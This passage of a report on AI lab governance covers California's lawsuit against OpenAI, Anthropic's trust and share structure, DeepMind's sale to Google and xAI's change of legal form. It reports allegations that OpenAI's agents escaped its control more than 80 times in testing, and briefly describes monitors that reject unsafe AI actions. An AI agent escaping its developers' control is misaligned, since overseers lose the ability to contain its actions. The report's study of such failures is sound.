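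OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect the agreement either. The framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release or the split between the nonprofit and the PBC. After the attack, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. A newer and narrower document, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's AI safety law SB 53 and similar European rules, mostly covers models that it deploys outside the company.

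### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September 2026, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued the company on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

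OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that the whole industry faces, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court ruled on any of the allegations in the week after the filing.

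The state brings one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance. Neither is for breach of the memorandum. Bonta may have had several reasons for choosing these claims, but both avoid the memorandum's weaknesses. The state can sue the PBC directly alongside the nonprofit. It can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did, without proving what any director was thinking. These laws also apply to anyone who does business in the state, so they would cover a future owner of OpenAI even if it had not signed the memorandum.

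The remedies are better too, although the penalty per violation is small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the nonprofit and one by the PBC, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × 2,500), too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently and reach a much higher total. The larger threats are an order to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and an injunction that could force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments.

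The suit partly addresses the worry that attorneys general are too busy to enforce anything. California's attorney general acted within four months, but the attack he was responding to had made headlines around the world. The memorandum already entitled his office to quarterly meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, yet if his allegations are right, he still could not get a full account of the incidents.

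### The promise to help a rival

The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This is meant to prevent a final race in which each side skips precautions for fear of losing. Keeping the promise could require OpenAI, whose investors expect returns, to give up the most valuable product it might ever make.

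The promise is still on OpenAI's website, and both attorneys general included the Charter in their terms. Paragraph 4 of the California memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware conditions are slightly firmer because they require the PBC to use those principles. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the promise.

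One obstacle is that, to decide whether the commitment had been triggered, a court would have to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI. Experts disagree about all three. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition, but OpenAI would have to forecast that for a competitor whose best work is secret. The Charter also leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so a judge who found that the condition had been met would have no agreed measure of whether "assisting" required money, computing power, staff or simply standing aside.

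Most of those with a reason to object if OpenAI broke its Charter promise to stop and help a rival have no legal right to enforce it. A rival that wanted the help has no contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI's investors would be glad to see the promise forgotten. The attorneys general could argue that ignoring it betrays the mission, but the directors could plausibly answer that OpenAI is the safest project, so the mission requires it to keep going. OpenAI might also avoid breaking the promise by rewriting the Charter, since changing the Charter is not one of the events that require 21 days' notice.

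Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts the commitment and to explain how it would carry it out. A useful reply would say how to test whether the commitment has been triggered and name someone outside the company to apply that test. Without those, whether OpenAI keeps the commitment depends on the convictions of whoever runs the company then.

### The planned listing

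OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he believed the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

If the PBC listed its shares, it would remain the same legal entity, so its certificate and its contract with the nonprofit would continue unless someone changed them. New shareholders would not automatically gain a vote on directors, because most new stock with that vote needs the nonprofit's approval. But companies commonly rewrite their certificates before they list, and the banks that sell the shares may press for terms that investors find familiar. OpenAI's critics have asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's approval right will remain after a listing. An amendment that materially reduced the Class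 N rights would require 21 days' notice to the attorney general, but one that weakened the clause on safety decisions might not.

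## Anthropic's listing: a trust and founders' share that keep control from investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already gone public, as OpenAI plans to do. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and was the largest on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

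Shareholders of a listed company normally elect its directors, so a bidder who buys enough shares can replace the whole board. Anthropic's new shareholders get part of the profits but very little of that power, because a trust chooses much of the board and seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic set out these arrangements in its S-1, the prospectus American companies file before they list, which it published on October 26 and amended on November 2. In it, Anthropic described the structure as having no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

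### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose directors who would keep the company to its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the design calls for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Sitting trustees elect new ones. The trust is legally a "purpose trust", run to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees are hard to police because there is no beneficiary who could sue them for neglecting their duties.

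The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was an early trustee.

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which the trustees vote as a unit. The share pays them nothing, and they cannot sell it. It lets them elect and remove a group of directors, and under the 2023 charter it also entitled them to advance notice of certain major decisions. They cannot run the company or give its staff orders. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that, according to a spokesperson, the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that this is still true under the prospectus. To replace the chief executive, the trustees would have to elect directors who agreed with them.

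The trust started with one director out of five. Under the company's charter, it was due to gain a majority by May 24, 2027, or within eight months of the board determining that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated from the company's fundraising that the trust probably had its majority by late 2024. But according to Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, Anthropic didn't announce a majority until April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trustees may have been slow to use a power they already had. Still, the clause had a weakness for anyone relying on it, because the eight months ran from the board's determination rather than from the day the money arrived.

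### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has divided its stock so that the right to profits and the right to vote mostly belong to different people.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 percent on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
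| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only to elect and remove Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N shares have almost nothing in common with OpenAI's shares of the same name, which give its nonprofit control of the board.

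The single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters however many Class A shares the company issues. These matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside the trust's group. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of the seven can decide. The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

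Anthropic justifies this by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, which gives the claim some support. But the share gives them the same votes whether or not they remain good stewards.

Investors used to be able to end the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's. One key difference was that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected to this power. Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

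The listing has moved the power to overrule the trust towards insiders. The founders and employees can now overrule it together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long review of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi. The employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic hands out almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given away much of her stock has less to gain from a higher share price, so the rule probably favours people who care about more than money. But employees also work for the founders and may have joined because they trust them. It would be surprising if most employees sided with the trustees in a dispute with the founders.

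### Counting the board seats

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and press accounts disagree about how many the trust fills. The Tech Portal reports that it fills four. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an edited version of a CTV News report, gives a more detailed count, in which the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

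Both accounts can be right. The prospectus gives Class T directors a majority of the seats, which means at least four on a board of seven, but the trust can freely choose only three of them. Thezvi's reading supports this, because he describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others.

The founders control the election of the other three directors through the Class F share, and Head Topics expects them to control the nominating committee as well. That committee can reject the trust's seventh nominee. Nasdaq normally requires its members to be independent directors, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. The exemption allowed Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, to join the committee.

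If the founders do control that committee, neither they nor the trust can secure four reliable votes without the other's agreement. The consent rule also covers removal, so the trustees cannot replace the seventh director on their own if she starts voting against them. If the two sides cannot agree on a candidate, the seat stays empty and the board may split three against three. A tied vote normally fails, which helps whichever side wants no change.

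### A hostile bid

Suppose a rival offers Anthropic's shareholders 30 percent more than the market price, and the founders object. The rival could buy every share on the market and still have less than half of the general vote. Buying out Amazon and Google, each of which held more than $100 billion of stock at the offer price, would not give it a majority either. Their Class N shares become voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, but the Class A holders' combined vote stays at 49.9 percent. Four founders can defeat the bid even if every other shareholder supports it. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult.

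This is good protection against the kind of takeover Shleifer and Summers described, in which a bidder replaces managers who would have kept their word. It protects much less against founders who want to sell. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders, including some options. At the offer price these are worth about $141 billion, so a 30 percent premium would add about $42 billion. The founders have promised to give 80 percent of their wealth to charity, but they can still want a larger fortune so that they have more to give.

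A merger needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so if the founders agreed to a sale, the trust would have to block it on the board. The trust's three directors would need the support of either the seventh director, whom both sides had accepted, or a founders' director. Public benefit status would at least give them a lawful reason to refuse. In Head Topics, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compared their position with that of Twitter's directors, who had to choose between selling to Elon Musk at a high price and resisting. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than what shareholders would receive.

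The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share goes to someone who isn't committed to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That duty would continue under a new owner, but it has the usual weakness of a public benefit corporation, because after a takeover the buyer would be the one entitled to enforce it.

### When the founders leave

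The Class F share depends on at least three of the seven founders remaining and keeping a minimum number of shares, according to a report relayed in September by Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share's special votes end. This takes at least 540 days in total, or about 18 months. The 90-day wait presumably prevents a sudden death or resignation from ending the founders' control by accident.

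Until then, when founders leave, those who remain still direct the full 50.1 percent of the vote. If five remain, three can decide how to use it, and if three remain, two can. Two people could therefore control the general vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, even if four other founders had left because they no longer trusted those two.

Once the Class F share is gone, the employees' Class E shares expire too. Class A shareholders can then elect the directors outside the trust's group. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors face election each year. Many companies once used this arrangement to slow down hostile bidders, who must win more than one annual vote to replace a board. A bidder for Anthropic would also face a board on which most of the seats belong to the trust.

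So after the transition the trustees would have more influence than anyone else. Thezvi expects them to run Anthropic by then, but he sees them as a body for good governance and doubts that their purpose is AI safety. The prospectus calls for trustees with expertise in AI safety, as well as national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the safety experts may not be in the majority.

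A buyer would then have good reason to look for a way around the trust. If a large majority of ordinary shareholders could again terminate it, as they could before the listing, a buyer might gradually buy enough stock to do so. The trust's protection would then depend on that much stock being too expensive to buy.

### A dispute over a costly safety measure

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trustees think it needs six more months of safety testing, but the founders want to release it. Neither the Class T share nor the Class F share carries a vote on releasing models. The founders who run the company would decide first, and the board could overrule them.

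The trustees could first give advice, which is part of the trust's role. If the founders ignored it, the trustees could tell their directors how strongly they felt, and could replace the three they choose freely. Those directors owe their duties to the company, so the trustees can't simply tell them how to vote. Even if all three supported the delay, the founders' decision would stand unless a fourth director, most likely the jointly approved one, voted with them. With four votes, the board could order the delay and dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused to carry it out.

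The founders couldn't use their 50.1 percent to remove the trust's directors in response, but they could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. Pressure from OpenAI's staff helped to bring back Sam Altman in November 2023. Customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, at the time whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. She seems to be right, because although the trust may be more predictable than OpenAI's old board, the people who built the models could still refuse to work for the company if its founders lost to the trust.

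If the delay reduced the share price by a tenth, the founders would lose about $14 billion on paper and the trustees would lose nothing. This makes the trustees better enforcers than the nonprofit that owns a quarter of OpenAI, because they don't gain when the share price rises. But it doesn't give them a strong reason to insist on caution. For that, they have to care enough about the people at risk to confront the founders.

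Suppliers add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing power and related infrastructure, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. Amazon and Google are both shareholders and among its largest suppliers, and Anthropic must pay much of the bill even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argued that such suppliers can influence a company without votes, and Anthropic's share classes don't limit that influence.

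For now, though, Anthropic could afford to delay one model by six months, and it could not plausibly blame a shortage of money if it refused. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing raised about $79 billion more for the company itself. Together, these are about three times its commitments for the next year.

Cautious founders could also disagree with impatient trustees. The founders would then be in a stronger position, because they manage the company and can keep testing until a majority of directors orders them to stop. The structure works best in this case, since no group of outside investors can force a release, and much less well when the people running the company are in a hurry.

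### The pledge to pause

The trust can replace directors but can't halt a release, and no share class obliges the company to stop when a model is dangerous. As in any public benefit corporation, Anthropic's directors must weigh the mission against profit, whereas OpenAI's must decide safety questions on the mission alone. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The company warned investors in the prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which gives the directors some protection if they choose caution but doesn't require them to.

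Anthropic made its clearest promise to pause in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became too capable for the safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

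The people who had made the promise withdrew it while Anthropic was still a private company under the same founders, nine months before its shares traded. The rewrite therefore shows that keeping investors out cannot by itself preserve a safety duty. The trust's directors did not become a majority until April, so we can't tell from the rewrite what a board with a trust majority would have done.

Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the dangerous systems still arrive, and the careful developer has less influence over how the others build them. It may also lose access to the most advanced models, which it needs for its safety research. Thezvi reports that the company took a similar position in its prospectus, where it accepted outside evaluators working within the company but said it would slow development only together with the rest of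 the industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to improve its own AI.

The argument has some force, because a pause that merely let a reckless rival take the lead could leave the public worse off. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the 2023 policy reserved from the start a right to revise the commitments if other developers declined to match them, so anyone who read the whole document could have seen that the promise was conditional.

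Critics reply that Anthropic's people did not present it this way. One longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus was bound to resist the Sirens. His account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, some of the staff believed that the company had given up its freedom to change course. A developer with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing. The critics make a good point that it most needs a binding promise when a rival is close behind, which is when the revised policy lets it continue.

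Neither version of the policy would have given an outsider much to enforce. Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, and under the new policy it also judges whether its lead is significant. A firmer commitment would have named an outside laboratory to run the tests and required someone else's consent to any policy change. The trust could have had that right of consent, and could still be given it.

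On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that the systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message published in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep, because ordinary shareholders cannot remove him for keeping it. But he gave no test for whether he had kept it and named nobody who could hold him to it. Shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements that cost them money, but courts often treat assurances this broad as too vague to support a claim, and the people with most reason to object if he broke his word might own no shares.

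## DeepMind and xAI: what happened to founding promises inside a larger company

Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes when they listed their company. DeepMind's founders sold their company outright to Google in 2014 and relied on Google's promises. xAI, which makes the Grok models, started with a legal form that included a public purpose, but gave up that form the following year. It now belongs to SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk also controls.

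### The terms of the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, an early 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. He could insist on conditions because he did not need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games.

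One condition concerned who would control AGI. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers, before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, so that Google could not take it over alone. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority from the start.

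In January 2016 Hassabis confirmed on the record to The Guardian that DeepMind had convened an internal board and that its discussions were confidential. The newspaper had asked about the board repeatedly since the sale and received no other on-the-record answer. DeepMind would not name the members.

The founders also reportedly obtained a ban on military use. When an interviewer later said to Hassabis that the 2014 contract had barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes, he didn't dispute it in his answer. Google and DeepMind have not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell how it defined military use, whether the ban was part of the Review Agreement, or whether it ever expired.

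Even if the press accounts are accurate, these terms would have been hard to enforce. Once the sale closed, Google owned the other party to the contract and could choose who ran it, and a subsidiary rarely sues its parent. No public account mentions an outsider with a right to enforce the agreement. The Ethics Board might have objected, but its only reported members were Google employees who were still waiting for part of their money from the sale. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at about £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their payout.

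### The health division

DeepMind's work with British hospitals was an early test of its independence. In 2016 it set up a health division under Suleyman to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. The app needed patients' records, and Suleyman wrote that their data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also created an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British healthcare and technology.

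One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying members owed no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company openly.

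In November 2018 Google absorbed the division, and DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind insisted that no hospital's contract had moved to Google, and that none would without the hospital's consent. Unlike the panel and the patients, the hospitals had signed contracts and the right to refuse a transfer. But each hospital could decide only about its own contract, so none could keep the division independent.

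### The failed bid for independence

The founders also spent years trying to give DeepMind a separate legal structure. They reportedly wanted something close to a nonprofit's status, with a partly independent board. The talks ended in 2021 without a deal.

By then their bargaining position was much weaker. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet covered the losses. Hassabis could have refused to sell in 2013 and kept the company, but by 2021 he could only threaten to resign. That threat gave him some leverage, because many researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google and might have followed him to a competitor. But he didn't leave when Google refused.

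Hassabis has since explained why he stopped asking for formal protections. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes his account from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about the company. He recalled wanting a "trustless" arrangement, one that would work without anyone's good faith. He came to believe that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis and that nobody could draw sensible bright lines years in advance. He concluded that it was better to earn Google's trust and take part in the discussion when a safety issue came up.

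Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, replies that a person at the table faces the same crisis with worse incentives, including company stock and friendships with colleagues. He also points out that Hassabis reached this view only after Google had turned him down. Hassabis is right that bright lines drawn early will often be in the wrong place. This is the problem of incomplete contracts, so it matters more who decides the cases nobody foresaw. Without a separate structure for DeepMind, Google had the power to decide them.

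In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. He gained staff and influence, but the merger made it less clear what the Review Agreement covered. If people from both laboratories build a model together on Google's computers, it is hard to tell whether the model is DeepMind's technology. Google could weaken the agreement this way without breaching it, because an owner is normally free to reorganise its business.

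Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would run the laboratory as a senior vice-president under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that three unnamed engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google described the move as an expanded role for Hassabis, focused on science and long-term strategy.

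### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, four years after buying DeepMind, Google adopted a weapons ban of its own. After employees protested against a military contract, the company gave up the contract and published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google then dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract. In the same year, DeepMind, its founders and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

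On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. When an interviewer asked him whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise, he said he had not. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that companies like his needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

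Turner objects that a company cannot delete its prohibitions and leave its principles unchanged. He seems right, because anyone could check a proposed contract against the old list, but a promise to weigh benefits against harms lets Google decide whether the contract is acceptable.

In April 2026 the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner considers the wording on weapons non-binding.

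Turner had tried for months to prevent such a deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have set limits on use and created a review body under Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Management could have overruled this body only by disclosing that it had done so in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Hassabis referred Turner to two senior policy managers who, according to Turner, never evaluated the proposal. More than 600 employees signed a letter against classified work. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign over Google's deal. Turner is a campaigner telling his own story, and he acknowledges that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations.

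His essay also includes some evidence in Google's favour. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of resources. The review may well have stopped a weapons project, but no outsider could have required Google to hold it or accept the result.

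| Promise | Evidence | Who owes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Board controls AGI technology (2014) | An unnamed source for the terms, Hassabis for the board's existence | Google, to a company it owns, if the agreement is still in force |
| No military use of DeepMind's technology (2014) | Press accounts that Hassabis did not dispute | Google, if the term is still in force |
| No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance (2018) | Google's published principles | Nobody, since February 2025 |
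| No support for lethal autonomous weapons (2018) | The signed public pledge | DeepMind and the individual signatories, as a moral duty |

### xAI drops its public purpose

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its performance every year and to publish a report.

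xAI gave up this status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported from state filings that CNBC had covered. Experts noted that it had never published the expected impact reports. Musk was in his legal fight with OpenAI at the time. A year later his own lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court papers in that case.

Musk ran xAI both before and after it dropped its public purpose, and nobody had bought the company at that point, so the founder's promise was not broken by a new owner. xAI did not need consent from a body like OpenAI's nonprofit, and the change drew so little attention that even a lawyer on Musk's side apparently missed it.

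### Two mergers and a listing

xAI bought Musk's social network X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* put xAI's value in the second deal at $250 billion. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company described both deals as transactions between entities under common control.

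SpaceX then listed its shares in June, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). Musk stayed in charge after the listing too. Public investors have one vote per share, while Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that Musk could decide any matter requiring shareholder approval. Anthropic also limits its investors' votes, but it has a trust with a mission to protect, and SpaceX described no such trust when it set out who would elect its board.

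xAI's published safety policy changed several times over the same period. The first version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), came out in February 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed in August, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) was the last before the sale to SpaceX. The company issued xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) as a subsidiary.

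| Date | Owner of xAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2025 | Musk and private investors | Applies only to future models not yet in development, and promises an update within three months |
| August 20, 2025 | The same, after the merger with X | Covers malicious use and loss of control, with thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" |
| December 30, 2025 | The same | Declares that it complies with California's law on advanced AI |
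| June 30, 2026 | SpaceX | Names xAI LLC as the responsible company, and uses terms from the European Union's code of practice |

The policy became more formal after the sale to SpaceX, probably more because of regulation than because of the new owner. xAI issued the December version two days before California's law took effect, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

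Park reported that Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. This is a single report from a minor outlet, but if it is correct, the company's fuller policy did not ensure even basic disclosure about a major release.

xAI LLC now owes the promises in the framework, and as a rule a parent company is not bound by its subsidiary's promises. If SpaceX moved Grok's development to another subsidiary, the voluntary parts of the framework would not automatically follow. A law that applies to whoever develops the model would. The same difference matters if the subsidiary is judgment-proof.

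SpaceX has its own reasons to care about xAI's conduct. It told investors that its subsidiary faced regulatory risk under the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters reported a more specific warning that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's technology. Listing its shares obliged SpaceX to disclose such risks but did not give the new shareholders enough votes to do anything about them.

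### Would the promises have failed anyway?

Google may have dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance for reasons unrelated to its purchase of DeepMind. It did so 11 years after the sale, and after adopting a public ban in the meantime, which suggests that it did not set out to break the seller's trust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and former Google employee, speculated that the company feared ill treatment by the Trump administration, though he had no inside information.

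Independent developers have also abandoned promises. xAI dropped its public purpose before either merger, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while its founders were still in charge. A Pentagon official named OpenAI alongside Google and SpaceX among the companies supporting military use of AI for all lawful purposes. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up putting financial interest first despite their different legal structures. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, an important exception that suggests an independent DeepMind could at least have said no.

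Shleifer and Summers's theory of broken trust therefore fits DeepMind poorly, because Google did not replace Hassabis, who kept his job for 12 years and helped to write the new principles. Grossman and Hart's theory fits better, because an owner's right to decide what the contract leaves open doesn't expire. Political pressure and the market may explain why Google wanted more freedom in 2025, and it needed no outsider's permission to take it because it owned DeepMind.

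It is unclear whether the 2014 military ban still bound Google in 2025. If the founders had released Google from it, they had traded a written limit for influence inside the company. If they had not, Google may have breached a contract that nobody who could sue wanted to enforce. The founders could have guarded against both possibilities in 2013 by giving an outside trustee a special share, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, and requiring the trustee's consent to any change. Google might have refused or offered less money, but the founders had the most bargaining power before the sale.

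### What Alphabet's money paid for

An independent DeepMind would have needed outside investors. It spent £200 million on staff alone in 2017, while it billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million for its services. Judging by OpenAI's history, those investors too would probably have wanted changes to its structure.

Alphabet's money supported safety research as well as more powerful models. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on the dangers of AGI and urged the industry to start planning for them, Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reported. In a post about the work, Google DeepMind (2025) described monitors that should reject an AI system's action, or pass it on for review, when they can't determine whether it is safe, and a training method meant to keep a system's long-term plans understandable to people. An internal AGI Safety Council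 under Legg is part of the same effort. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind's.

No one can know how much of this an independent DeepMind would have done. Alphabet could provide the models and computing power the research needed, but it also decides whether to keep providing them. Legg's council is internal, like the old Ethics Board, and no public document gives it the right to overrule Google. The published research is more secure because other laboratories can use it whatever Google decides.

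## Microsoft and OpenAI: rights that depend on declaring AGI

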